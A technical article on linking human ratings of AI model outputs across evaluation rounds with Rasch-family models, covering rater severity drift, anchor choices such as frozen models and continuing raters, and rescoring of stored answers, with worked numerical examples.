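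The adjustment also assumes that the six questions measure one thing, which these data do not support. A single-factor model fitted the ratings badly. Raters agreed fairly well about political affiliation (intraclass correlation 0.615) but hardly at all about policy breaches (0.025). UNSURE was not the most likely response at any level of harm, so the three-point scale worked more or less as a choice between yes and no.

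Raters sometimes differ little in severity. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 249 replies from an AI programming tutor on five criteria. Their many-facet model showed minimal differences in severity between the experts.

### The dispute over misfit

Analysts disagree about what to change when ratings do not fit the model. Those in the Rasch tradition attribute the misfit to the ratings or the rubric. Linacre writes in the manual for the Facets program that the latent variable is the truth, and that data that do not fit the Rasch model give a distorted picture of it. The distortion may be informative, for example by revealing a wrong scoring key, but these analysts respond by correcting the key, retraining the rater or setting the ratings aside rather than changing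 the model.

The argument for this strictness is invariance. If the data fit the model, two answers differ by the same number of logits whichever rater scores them, because the rater's severity cancels out. The Council of Europe chapter calls this the most important advantage of Rasch models over the alternatives.

Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, take the opposite view. Raters do differ in how consistently they score and in which categories they favour, they argue, and a model that ignores this will estimate quality less accurately. Their version is

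$$\log\frac{P_{nirk}}{P_{nir(k-1)}}=\alpha_r\alpha_i(\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_r-\tau_{rk}).$$

The new term, α with the subscript r, is each rater's consistency, meaning how closely the rater's scores follow the latent score. A rater with a low value gives quite different scores to answers of similar quality. The other α describes how sharply a task or criterion distinguishes good work from bad. The thresholds now have the subscript r too, so each rater can use the categories differently.

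The two sides disagree mainly over α, which removes the invariance that Rasch analysts prize. Rater-specific thresholds are less contentious, since Linacre and colleagues proposed them too. In the histotechnology examination, these thresholds barely changed the order of the candidates, which correlated at 0.998 with their order under common thresholds. Linacre and colleagues concluded that common thresholds were good enough for well-trained judges. They added that rater-specific thresholds make the results harder to generalise, because every new judge adds a set of values to estimate instead of one.

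Uto and Ueno tested their generalized model on simulated ratings of 30 examinees by ten raters. When six raters were both erratic and prone to overusing a few categories, the typical error in standardised ability was 0.211 with the generalized model and 0.291 with a Rasch model that had rater-specific thresholds. When only two raters overused a few categories and none were erratic, the Rasch model had a slightly smaller error, 0.125 against 0.129.

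They also had 34 students write four essays each and score one another's work. They repeatedly selected five ratings per student at random, estimated each student's ability from them, and checked how well the estimates agreed. Even with these untrained raters, the generalized model had only a modest advantage. Its average correlation was 0.651, compared with 0.617 for the Rasch model and 0.597 for plain averages. With ten ratings per student, the gap between the two models was smaller, at 0.774 for the generalized model and 0.764 for the Rasch model.

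The extra values are also hard to estimate. On a five-point scale, each rater has one value in the simplest many-facet model and five in the generalized one. In simulations with 30 examinees, three tasks and five raters, the typical error was 0.09 for severity, 0.34 for the thresholds and 0.39 for consistency, which has a typical value of 1. With 100 examinees and five tasks, the error fell to 0.18 for the thresholds and 0.13 for consistency.

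A rater can also be consistent without being careful. Uto and Ueno told three additional raters to spend no more than 15 seconds on each essay and expected them to be inconsistent. These raters' consistency values, from 1.16 to 1.34, were higher than those of most of the student raters.

The Rasch model's main advantage for comparisons over time is that a change in a rater's severity shifts the log odds by the same amount on every answer. If severity rises by half a logit, the log odds fall by half a logit, so the evaluator has only one unknown constant to fix with an anchor. In the generalized model, the evaluator must fix the size of the unit as well as the position of zero, because doubling every latent score, difficulty, severity and threshold while halving every rater's consistency leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

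Uto and Ueno settle both by assuming that latent scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is reasonable for one examination. But if we fitted the March and September data separately, this assumption would work like setting the mean latent score to zero both times, so a decline in the AI model would show up as a rise in the raters' severity.

The Rasch model can also go wrong if raters become less consistent. When answers are rated as acceptable or not, a rater with a consistency of 1 accepts an answer 2 logits above their severity 88.1% of the time. If consistency drops to 0.5, the rate falls to 73.1%, as if the answer had become 1 logit worse. For an answer 2 logits below the rater's severity, the same drop raises acceptance from 11.9% to 26.9%, as if the answer had become 1 logit better. Most answers from a good AI model are above the rater's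 severity, so a Rasch analysis would make the AI model appear to have declined. The generalized model can detect the drop in consistency, provided the evaluation also includes some poor answers.

Analysts can reasonably use the Rasch model for the main comparison, since it needs less data and its severities are easier to follow from round to round. They can then fit the generalized model as a check. If the two models lead to different conclusions about whether the AI model changed, the raters' consistency or use of categories needs a closer look. As given here, neither model lets a rater's severity vary by round or topic.

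### OpenAI's summaries and the problem of separate fits

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model with rater-specific thresholds to ratings that OpenAI had collected for its research on learning from human feedback. Fifteen raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries from 19 sources, called policies in the paper. Most of the sources were language models, but one was a set of human-written summaries and another copied the first three sentences of each article.

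Two raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but agreement was weak after correction for chance. This was partly because most raters gave so many 7s, the top score, that much of the agreement could arise by chance. Rater 10 stood out as both severe and inclined to use the middle of the scale.

The adjustment changed the ranking. T5, with 11 billion parameters, had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model OpenAI trained on summaries of the same kind of news article. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above both of these models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw averages misrepresented how good the systems were, though they call their analysis a proof of concept.

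Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted each policy separately because their model with a term for the policy failed. The new ranking is valid only if the 19 fits share a scale, but they do not state how they set the zero point in each fit.

Suppose each panel's ratings are fitted separately, with the raters' average severity set to zero. Systems A and B are equally good, with a true latent score of 1.0. A's raters have severities of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and B's raters have severities of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. A's panel averages zero, so A keeps its score of 1.0. B's panel averages 0.5, so the fit subtracts 0.5 from each severity and from the latent score, and B comes out at 0.5. Each fit corrects for differences among the raters within a panel, but the difference between the panels remains and looks like a difference in quality between the systems.

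If each fit instead sets the average latent score to zero, every system's average is about zero, so ranking the systems by those averages is meaningless.

The first problem is less serious because of how OpenAI assigned the work. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they handled, so the systems had much the same panel, and fits that centre rater severity at zero should have similar zero points. But this overlap makes the change in ranking harder to explain. A harsh rater who scores every system lowers all their averages, so correcting for severity should barely change their order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point to the severe raters who scored one of the winning models, including Rater 10, but Rater 10 also scored many of the other systems.

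Estimation error could also plausibly explain why the raters' severities varied from one system to another. Only 371 summaries, about 20 per system, had scores from at least two raters. Unless the analyst makes further assumptions, only those 20 or so summaries connect up to 15 raters within a fit. On a seven-point scale with separate thresholds for each rater, the analyst must estimate six values per rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that many of the severity estimates came from small samples.

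Cong and colleagues handled separate fits more cautiously. They set the average latent score to zero for both the human panel and the panel of language models. This ruled out comparing averages, so they compared correlations, which do not depend on where zero lies. They also measured how far the ratings of each summary differed from the model's predictions, to see whether the same cases were hard for both panels to judge. Since that measure could depend on the separate fits, they repeated the analysis with one model for all the ratings. The correlation between the panels on this measure rose only from 0.145 to 0.170, so their conclusion that the panels had difficulty with different cases did not depend on the separate fits.

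A similar check is possible for OpenAI's summaries. An analyst could fit one model to all the ratings, with a latent score for each summary and one severity for each rater. The model would not need a term for the policy. All 371 shared summaries would help to connect the raters, and the analyst could then average each system's latent scores on a single scale. This assumes that each rater was equally severe towards all 19 systems. If the human-feedback models still ranked highest, the new ranking would be much more convincing.

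## Linking rounds through common prompts, raters and frozen models

To compare two rounds, the analyst needs an anchor, something that appears in both rounds and that the analyst assumes has not changed. Linking uses anchors to put the estimates from both rounds on one scale. Equating is the strictest kind of linking. It aims to make scores on different versions of a test interchangeable for any purpose (Moses, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, 2025).

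Equating two versions of a test has six requirements. Both versions must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. Candidates should have no reason to prefer one version, whatever their ability. The conversion should come out the same whichever group of people supplies the data, and converting a score to the other version and back should return the original score. Moses treats these as ideals that real tests are unlikely to meet in full. The conditions of measurement include scoring, so two rounds whose raters may apply different standards do not fully meet the requirements. Someone evaluating AI models can still link the rounds, but the quality of the link will be limited by the quality of its anchors.

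### A worked link

When two groups take different tests, a testing programme can include some of the same questions in both tests. The common questions show how much the groups differ in ability, and any remaining difference in scores comes from the difficulty of the tests. The SAT, the American college admission test, used this design as early as 1941.

In an AI evaluation, prompts can play the part of the questions. Suppose the organiser replaces most of the prompts between March and September but keeps five. For now, assume that the panel and its standards stay the same. The analyst fits each round separately, setting the average prompt difficulty to zero both times, and gets these values for the five common prompts:

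| Common prompt | Difficulty in March | Difficulty in September | March minus September |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

The five prompts look easier in September only because the rest of the September set is harder. Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, give the formula for the correction, which they call mean/mean linking:

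$$v=\bar\delta_{\text{March}}-\bar\delta_{\text{September}}=0.10-(-0.30)=0.40 .$$

The analyst adds v to every difficulty and every latent score from September. If v is 0.40, and version 1 of the model had a latent score of 1.00 in March and version 2 had 0.70 in September, version 2 scores 1.10 on the March scale, so the apparent decline of 0.30 becomes a gain of 0.10.

Linking rounds with different panels requires a second constant. Linacre (1998), in *Linking Constants with Common Items and Judges*, calculates one link from the common items and another from the common judges. The many-facet Rasch model subtracts both difficulty and severity from the latent score, so the latent score must rise by the sum of the two links. Suppose the raters who served in both rounds had an average severity of 0.20 relative to the March panel and −0.05 relative to the September panel. If their standards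 have not changed, the September panel is 0.25 logits harsher than the March panel. Version 2's latent score then becomes 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 1.35. If the two links have independent standard errors of 0.10 and 0.12, their sum has a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.12²), or about 0.16.

### Separate, fixed and concurrent estimation

The worked example used separate calibration, in which the analyst fits each round alone and then calculates the shift. Briggs, in *IRT Equating using mirt*, describes two alternatives. With fixed anchor parameters, the analyst estimates the anchors' values from the March data and holds them at those values when fitting the September data. In concurrent calibration, the analyst fits both rounds together and gives each anchor a single value.

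Briggs demonstrates the methods with two simulated tests that share ten questions. Five hundred simulated students take each test, and the second group's true average ability is 0.5 higher. Before linking, both groups have an average of zero because the software sets each group's average to zero. Three ways of calculating the link from separate fits put the second group 0.45, 0.49 and 0.58 higher, and fixing the anchors puts it 0.50 higher. All four methods detect the difference, but one simulated data set is not enough to determine which is most accurate.

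Fischer and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using 25-question tests on four occasions, with three to nine questions shared between consecutive occasions. Fixed parameters and mean/mean linking performed almost identically. Concurrent calibration produced a solution in only 813 of 1,600 attempts, so they advise against it when there are few anchor questions. It can work with enough overlap. Mary Lunz pooled 17 administrations of a practical examination over ten years and placed every candidate, judge, project and task on one scale.

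Errors can also build up when each round is linked to the one before. In simulations by Fischer and colleagues that linked occasions this way, with 500 people per test, the typical error in the group's average rose from 0.06 logits on the second occasion to 0.10 on the fourth. An evaluator who links monthly rounds this way adds a little error each month. Linking every round directly to the first avoids this buildup, provided that some anchors from the first round are still usable.

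Robitzsch (2024), in *Bias and Linking Error in Fixed Item Parameter Calibration*, showed that fixing anchors that have shifted biases the results, even if the shifts average zero, and that adding anchors does not remove the bias. The bias in a group's average ability was tiny, exceeding 0.01 only when the shifts had a standard deviation of at least 0.5 logits. The bias in the spread of ability was larger.

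Separate calibration is the best starting point for a small AI evaluation because it lets the analyst see how far each anchor moved before relying on it. Once the anchors pass this check, holding their values fixed keeps the published March results unchanged, whereas concurrent calibration re-estimates those results every time a round is added.

### Possible anchors in an AI evaluation

Anchors have to link all but one of the three facets (models, prompts and raters), as Linacre notes in *Equating tests*, a page of the Facets manual. Using prompts and raters as anchors leaves the models' latent scores free to change, while using prompts and frozen models leaves the raters' severity free to change.

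| Anchor | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common prompts | Difficulty of those prompts | Latent scores and severity, which still need another anchor | The developer trains the model on the prompts, or the correct answers change |
| Continuing raters | Severity of those raters | Latent scores and the severity of new raters | The continuing raters become harsher or milder together |
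| Machine-scored questions | The answer key and the questions' difficulty | Severity of the whole panel | The questions measure something different from the rated answers |
| Frozen models that answer again | Latent scores of those models | Severity of the whole panel and latent scores of new models | The vendor or operator alters the model, or raters change their view of its style in particular |

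In school testing, Liao, Wang and Cao (2019) point out in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* that candidates tend to remember essay prompts, so later candidates may know them in advance. A developer can likewise train a model on prompts from an earlier round. This training makes the common prompts easier for the model than the new ones, so the new prompts look harder than they are and the model's linked score is too high.

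A frozen model is the only anchor in the table that goes through the same rating process as the new version without relying on the raters' stability. Take the honesty evaluation, with its drop of 0.51 logits. Suppose the panel also rated a frozen model's answers to the same 200 prompts in both rounds. When the analyst holds severity constant, the frozen model's latent score appears to fall by 0.30. The frozen model cannot have become less honest, so the panel must have become 0.30 logits harsher. The new version accounts for the rest:

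$$-0.51-(-0.30)=-0.21 .$$

This subtraction also works if the organiser has replaced all the prompts. The frozen model's score then falls because of both harder prompts and harsher raters, but these affect the new version equally, so they cancel.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The drop of 0.51 had a standard error of about 0.15. If the frozen model receives as many ratings, its own change has a similar standard error, and the standard error of the corrected change is √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.21. The estimated decline of 0.21 is therefore only one standard error from zero. With four frozen models, each with as many ratings, the standard error would drop to about 0.17. Part of this noise arises because a frozen model may word its answers differently each time. Rescoring stored answers avoids this source of noise.

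Using several frozen models also helps show whether one of them has changed. If three appear to fall by about 0.30 and a fourth by 0.90, the vendor may have altered the fourth. An anchor should resemble the material it links, as Moses stresses for test questions, so it makes sense to choose frozen models close in quality to the versions being compared. Ratings of a very weak model, whose answers nearly everyone rejects, give little information about how the panel judges good answers.

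### Checking continuing raters

Many evaluations have no frozen model and rely on returning raters to link rounds. Testing programmes have long done the same. *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time* (O'Neill, 1999) describes how psychometricians first compare each returning rater's severity with its earlier value. If one or two raters have changed position relative to the others, the programme treats them as new raters, estimates their severity afresh, and uses the remaining raters to link the rounds.

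Suppose five raters return, and the analyst subtracts each rater's September severity from their March severity. Four of the shifts are 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, which average 0.25. The fifth is −0.55, so that rater has become 0.80 logits harsher relative to the others. If each severity estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the difference of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.24, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Using all five raters gives a link of 0.09. Dropping the fifth gives 0.25, which raises the AI model's linked score by 0.16 logits.

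Linacre's manual recommends plotting one round's values against the other's. Stable anchors lie close to a line parallel to the line of equality, and the analyst stops treating clear exceptions as common to both rounds. If the remaining points still form a cloud, the manual suggests anchoring them as a group, which fixes their average but not each rater's value.

A rater can be useful without being a good anchor. O'Neill contrasts one rater whose severity hardly varies over six administrations with another whose severity rises and falls between them. The second rater is consistent within each administration, so the programme can still use the scores, but it should estimate that rater's severity again each time. Lunz, in *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model*, reports a similar case in which one of the common graders was very lenient in the first of three administrations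 and significantly more severe in the other two.

Comparing raters with one another does not always show whose severity has changed. In an example from O'Neill, four raters have known severities, and on the next occasion two of them, A and C, appear more lenient than B and D by about the same amount. Either A and C have become more lenient or B and D have become more severe. O'Neill suggests trusting whichever pair has been steadier in the past. This is sensible, but the analyst also estimated those past severities by linking. If the whole panel had been getting more severe for years, every rater's record could still look steady.

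When all the returning raters become harsher by the same amount, their relative positions don't change, so the check does not detect the drift and the link shows it as a decline in the AI model. Adding new raters does not solve the problem. Suppose five of the ten raters in the honesty evaluation return, each 0.51 logits harsher than before, and the analyst assumes that they have not changed. The link through these raters and the model's latent score will both be 0.51 logits too low. The new raters cannot reveal the error because they have no March ratings for comparison. The analyst can therefore use continuing raters to correct for new raters and detect individual drift, but needs outside evidence, such as a frozen model, to show that the group as a whole has not drifted.

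### How many anchors are enough

The minimum in Linacre's manual is five common elements in each facet, which means five raters and five tasks if both are used for linking. Uto found no justification for this number and checked it using simulated performance tests scored on a five-point scale, fixing the values of the common raters and tasks.

Uto set a threshold for a link's accuracy by simulating pairs of tests that needed no link because their examinees, raters and tasks came from the same distributions. The threshold was the average error in those runs plus two standard deviations. A link passed if its average error over 30 repetitions was below the threshold. The table gives roughly the smallest total number of common raters and tasks with which a link passed.

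| Examinees | Change in the new test | Raters scoring each performance | Common raters and tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Average ability 0.2 logits lower | All 10 | 2 |
| 100 | Average ability 0.5 lower | All 10 | 3 |
| 100 | Average ability 0.5 lower, and tasks harder or raters harsher by 0.5 | All 10 | 5 or 6 |
| 100 | Average ability 0.5 lower | 2 of 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | Average ability 0.5 lower | 4 of 20 | 10 |
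| 1,000 | Average ability 0.5 lower | 2 of 20 | 12 |

The mix of common tasks and raters matters as well as their total number. When two of ten raters scored each performance, four common tasks and two common raters passed, but three of each narrowly failed. A pass also allows larger errors when the data are sparse. The threshold was about 0.14 logits when every rater scored everything and about 0.40 in the last row, because errors there were large even when no link was needed.

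Linacre's five and five were more than enough for the small tests and slightly too few for the largest and sparsest one. These counts do not transfer directly to AI evaluation, because Uto simulated many examinees and at most ten tasks, while AI evaluation usually has a handful of models and hundreds of prompts. Uto advises organisers to simulate their own design and has published the programs to do it.

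Uto then repeated the simulations with anchors that drifted. All ten raters scored everything, and about half of the anchors changed by random amounts that averaged zero. These changes had a standard deviation of 0.10 logits for raters and 0.05 for tasks, values based on studies of real drift. With drift, accurate linking required about one or two additional common raters and tasks.

This is reassuring about individual drift but tells us nothing about shared drift. If two of four common raters shift independently with a standard deviation of 0.10 logits, the four-rater average shifts with a standard deviation of only √2 × 0.10/4, or about 0.035, because the two shifts partly cancel and are averaged with two raters who didn't change. If all the raters become 0.10 logits harsher, the average moves by the full 0.10, whether there are four raters or 40.

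Linacre's manual describes five anchors as a rule of thumb and gives a reason for using several, but not for choosing five. One common element would work in principle, according to Linacre, but would provide no quality control. With a single common rater, an evaluator cannot tell whether that rater has drifted. Uto's simulations measured accuracy without a step for finding and removing bad anchors, so they cannot show that one or two anchors are enough in practice. An evaluator who expects to drop one or two raters should start with at least five, even if two would give an accurate link.

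### Linking through machine-scored questions

Another way to avoid depending on raters is to link only through questions that a machine scores against a fixed key. Many school tests combine multiple-choice questions with written answers. *Multidimensionality and the Equating of a Mixed-Format Math Examination* (Sykes, Hou and colleagues, 2002) reports that some researchers proposed using only the multiple-choice questions as anchors, which would correct for differences between the people who scored the written answers in different years. It would also save time, because the programme would not need a separate study of rater drift.

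An AI evaluator could give both versions of a model several hundred factual questions with known answers. If version 2 does exactly as well as version 1, the analyst keeps its latent score at 1.00 and attributes the entire 0.51 drop in honesty ratings to harsher raters.

Tate objected in 2000 that multiple-choice questions and written answers may measure different abilities, which need not change together. He simulated a test in which the two abilities correlated at 0.6 and the one measured by written answers rose sharply. Linking through multiple-choice questions alone underestimated the gain, because most of it did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. The honesty evaluation could go wrong in the same way. If version 2 has started to pad its longer answers with invented details, short factual questions may show no change, and the analyst will mistake a real decline in honesty for rater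 drift.

Sykes and colleagues found a related problem in real data from a mathematics test for ten- and eleven-year-olds, which measured two abilities partly related to question format. They compared links made with different sets of anchors, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 50 points. Links from two sets that balanced the abilities differed by 2.72 points. Links from sets weighted towards one ability differed from the balanced standard by 3.44 and 6.46 points. Nearly all of the 6.46-point difference was bias, so testing more pupils would not have removed it.

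A moderate correlation may be enough when the groups differ little. Liao and colleagues cite simulations by Lee and others in which the two formats each made up half of the score. When the groups' anchor scores differed by 0.10 standard deviations, a correlation of 0.70 between the formats kept the error below half a point. But correlation is only indirect evidence for the link, which requires the two abilities to have changed by the same amount. Two qualities can be correlated across many AI models even when one new version improves in one and declines in the other.

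Liao and colleagues tested linking through multiple-choice questions alone on two forms of a licensing examination for teachers. These questions carried 70% of the marks, and scores on them correlated at about 0.70 with scores on the written answers. The study measured error against a link based on rescored written answers. Ignoring the change in scoring standards gave errors of 0.91 and 0.75 points on the two forms. The multiple-choice link reduced them only to 0.80 and 0.68, still above the half point that the programme considers large. When the link used the same sample of earlier candidates as the rescoring, its error on the second form was 0.84, larger than with no correction. It did better for the middle 80% of candidates, with an error of 0.50 on both forms.

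Those conditions were favourable because the anchor supplied most of the total score. In an honesty evaluation, people usually rate every answer that counts towards the score. Liao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which multiple-choice questions made up only a third of the score, and linking through them produced about three times as much error as linking with rescoring. For AI models, machine-scored questions are therefore more useful as a cross-check than as the only anchor.

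Linking rounds requires a fixed scoring key. If a language model grades open answers, it is a rater too, and its standards can change when the developer updates it. In *Examining the Effects of Changes in Automated Rater Bias and Variability*, Boyer (2018) simulated such changes in automated essay scoring and found that they made linked scores less comparable, particularly near the top and bottom of the scale.

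## Rescoring stored answers to measure the panel's shift

A stored answer cannot change between rounds, so if the current panel gives a large set of stored answers lower scores than the earlier panel did, the scoring has become harsher. Tate (1999), in *A cautionary note on IRT-based linking of tests with polytomous items*, argued that testing programmes have to change the linking procedure used for multiple-choice questions when they apply it to essays and other work that raters judge, if the raters' severity or consistency may vary from year to year. Published discussions had seemed to suggest that the same procedure would suit both.

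Tate's solution was to have the second year's scorers rescore the work of a random sample of the first year's candidates. As Liao and colleagues explain, the programme can then compare the two years' candidates directly because the same scorers have judged both groups. Tate designed the method for tests with only written answers and extended it in 2000 to tests that also contain multiple-choice questions.

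### The honesty evaluation solved

In the honesty evaluation, the acceptance rate fell from 73.1% for version 1 in March to 62.0% for version 2 in September. We can't tell from those ratings alone whether the model became less honest or the panel became harsher. Suppose the organiser kept version 1's 200 answers and mixes them with version 2's answers in September. The panel rates each old answer twice, without knowing which version wrote it, and accepts the old answers 64.6% of the time.

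| Answers | Ratings in March | Ratings in September |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 73.1% (1.00 logits) | 64.6% (0.60 logits) |
| Version 2 | – | 62.0% (0.49 logits) |

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the latent scores of the two versions, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ the panel's average severity in March and September. The top row shows the same answers rated twice, so their quality cancels and the difference is the panel's shift:

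$$(\theta_1-\rho_1)-(\theta_1-\rho_2)=\rho_2-\rho_1=1.00-0.60=0.40 .$$

The September column shows two versions rated by the same panel, so severity cancels and the difference is the change in the model:

$$(\theta_2-\rho_2)-(\theta_1-\rho_2)=\theta_2-\theta_1=0.49-0.60=-0.11 .$$

The panel became 0.40 logits harsher, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the original drop of 0.51. The two September logits have standard errors of 0.103 and 0.105, so the model's change of −0.11 has a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.18. Version 2 may be somewhat less honest than version 1, but the ratings are also consistent with no change or a small improvement.

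This last calculation does not use the March ratings. An analyst could also subtract the panel's shift of 0.40 from the drop of 0.51. Both figures contain the same sampling error from March, so the error cancels. This makes rescoring more precise than having a frozen model answer again, with a standard error of 0.15 rather than 0.21. Rescoring also requires only 400 extra ratings, all in September, whereas the frozen model required 400 extra in each round.

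The calculation assumes that all the ratings are independent. If they are not, the standard error could be as high as 0.21. The calculation also ignores the fact that both versions answered the same prompts. When one version does badly on a prompt, the other often does too. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt removes this shared variation and makes the estimate more precise.

The other assumption is that all of a version's answers are equally good. If half of version 1's answers had a latent score of 3.00 and half had 0.04, the panel would still have accepted 73.1% in March. But it would have to become 0.56 logits harsher, instead of 0.40, to bring acceptance down to 64.6%, because nearly all raters would still accept the better half. If version 2 had the same spread, its decline would be 0.17 instead of 0.11, and the standard error would grow in about the same proportion. A many-facet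 Rasch model with a latent score for each answer can allow for these differences.

Rescoring measures the panel's total shift, whatever its cause. If half the raters had been replaced between March and September, the 0.40 would combine the drift of those who stayed with the difference between those who left and their replacements. The estimate of the model's change would still be valid. However, both versions must answer the same prompts, because rescoring doesn't correct for differences in prompt difficulty.

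### Rating all versions together

Because only the September ratings matter for comparing the versions, it is best to rate every version of interest in the same round. The organiser removes version names and dates, since raters may expect the newer version to be better, then shuffles the answers into one queue and gives each rater a similar mix of versions. Shuffling matters because severity can change within days or even hours. If the panel rated all the new answers on Monday and all the old ones on Friday, the comparison would again depend on the raters staying equally severe.

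The examination that Liao and colleagues studied used this design. For each of the examination's two forms, the programme randomly selected more than 500 earlier candidates and mixed their written answers with the new ones. Two scorers judged each answer independently, and an expert resolved any large disagreements, as for the new candidates.

The main drawback is cost, which rises with every version. The table compares four designs over six rounds, with one new version per round, 400 ratings for each version included, and acceptance rates close to those in the honesty evaluation. The standard errors assume independent ratings.

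| Versions rated in each round | Ratings in round 6 | Ratings over six rounds | Standard error of version 6 minus version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version only | 400 | 2,400 | Cannot separate model from panel |
| New and previous | 800 | 4,400 | 0.33 |
| New, previous and first | 1,200 | 6,000 | 0.15 |
| All | 2,400 | 8,400 | 0.15 or slightly less |

Rating only the new and previous versions links version 6 to version 1 through five comparisons, which is why the standard error of that method is so large. Including version 1 every time takes far fewer ratings than rating everything and is almost as precise, so it is probably the best choice for most evaluators.

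The organiser can also save money by rescoring fewer old answers. In the honesty evaluation, cutting the ratings of old answers from 400 to 200 raises the standard error from 0.15 to 0.18, and cutting them to 100 raises it to 0.23. Greater precision would be expensive. The panel would have to rate each version about 2,800 times, preferably using many more prompts, for a decline of 0.11 to equal two standard errors.

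Another way to reduce the work is to have one person rescore each old answer instead of two. Liao and colleagues tested this and found that the linked scores differed from those based on full rescoring by 0.13 to 0.30 points on average, well below the programme's half-point threshold. But the scores tended to be too high for weak candidates and too low for strong ones. Two people scored each new answer and an expert settled disagreements, while one person rescored each old answer and nobody corrected the mistakes.

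An AI evaluator should therefore apply the same procedure to old and new answers, including the number of raters and how they resolve disagreements. Procedures can also change between rounds. NCES reports that scorers of the national writing assessment often discussed difficult answers in pairs or groups in 2002 but scored every answer individually in 2007, and agreement statistics differed significantly between the two years. If an evaluator made such a change, the difference between old and new scores would reflect the procedure as well as the raters' standards. Comparing versions within the current round would avoid this problem.

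### Evidence from testing programmes

Yen, Ochieng and colleagues, in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, applied Tate's approach to a statewide reading and writing assessment in grades 4, 6 and 8. The samples included about 1,200 pupils from one year and 2,000 from the next. The writing test combined 32 to 40 multiple-choice questions with one essay, which two raters each scored from 0 to 5. Adjusting for the raters' shift significantly changed the estimates for the writing test and altered pupils' proficiency classifications.

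The raters weren't consistently harsher or more lenient across grades and subjects. Liao and colleagues found the same inconsistency within a single examination. On one form, the new scorers lowered the average of the rescored candidates by 0.84 points out of 114, mainly by being stricter with middling answers. On the other form, they raised it by 0.72 points out of 113, mainly by being more lenient with weak answers. So someone evaluating AI models shouldn't assume that raters always become harsher, or use a correction measured on honesty ratings to adjust harmlessness ratings.

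Both shifts were less than a tenth of a standard deviation, on an exam where most marks did not depend on raters, and pass-fail decisions barely changed. But Liao and colleagues warn that a series of small shifts in the same direction could substantially change the standard for passing. The same could happen to an AI evaluation that runs every month.

This study used rescoring as the standard for judging the other methods, so it cannot show how accurate rescoring itself is. *Equating of Mixed-Format Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008) compared rescoring with three alternatives. Linking through multiple-choice questions alone, or through written answers that nobody rescored, produced much larger bias than linking with rescoring. The smallest overall error came from a design that needs no anchor because it relies partly on groups of candidates with equal ability.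 For tests consisting only of written answers, *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008) found that rescoring and the equal-groups design had similar error. The equal-groups design does not help in comparing two versions of an AI model, because it assumes the versions are equal, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

### Choosing which answers to rescore

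Testing programmes often summarise a rescore by the percentage of answers that received the same score both times. NCES advises that this percentage should be close to the agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. Good agreement depends on the scale and ranges from nearly 100% on a simple two-point mathematics question to 60% on a six-point writing task. Programmes also use a paired t-test, which divides the average change in score by its standard error. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) that both statistics can mislead when the programme selects answers according to their original scores.

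Programmes select answers this way because, when very few candidates earned the top score, a random sample will contain too few of their answers to show whether scorers still recognise top work. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, explain that taking extra answers from the rare categories solves this problem. Someone evaluating an AI model that is rarely dishonest might likewise want extra answers that were rejected as dishonest.

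McClellan and colleagues give an example in which raters accept 80% of answers. A second rater scoring the same answers in the same round accepts 90% of those the first accepted and 40% of those the first rejected. Suppose an organiser takes 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers from March and has the September panel rescore them. The table shows the expected results for an unchanged panel and for one that has become harsher.

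| Score in March | Answers rescored | Accepted by an unchanged panel | Accepted by a harsher panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Rejected | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 50 |

The March raters had accepted 50 of these 100 answers. The unchanged panel accepts 65, so it looks 15 percentage points more lenient, and the paired t-test gives t = 3.1, a clear false alarm. Some rejected answers were decent but got a harsh rater or an unlucky judgment, and these tend to do better the second time. Some accepted answers were lucky and tend to do worse, but the two effects do not balance when the sample has equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers.

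The harsher panel accepts 50, so it looks unchanged and t is exactly 0. But across all the March answers, it would accept only 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, a fall of 12 points. McClellan and colleagues note that some selections leave almost no chance of detecting a real change.

Agreement rates have the same weakness. Two raters within the March round agree on 84% of answers, but the unchanged September panel agrees with the March scores on only 75 of the 100 selected answers. McClellan and colleagues work out a variant in which 90% of the rescored answers had originally been accepted. Agreement then rises to 87% while kappa falls from 0.50 to 0.41, although scoring has not changed.

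The remedy is to compare answers that received the same original score. Among answers that the first March rater accepted, the analyst compares the second March rater's scores with those of the September panel, and then does the same for the rejected answers. Donoghue and Sgammato tested several ways of combining these comparisons. The best was

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k(\bar x_k-\bar y_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}} .$$

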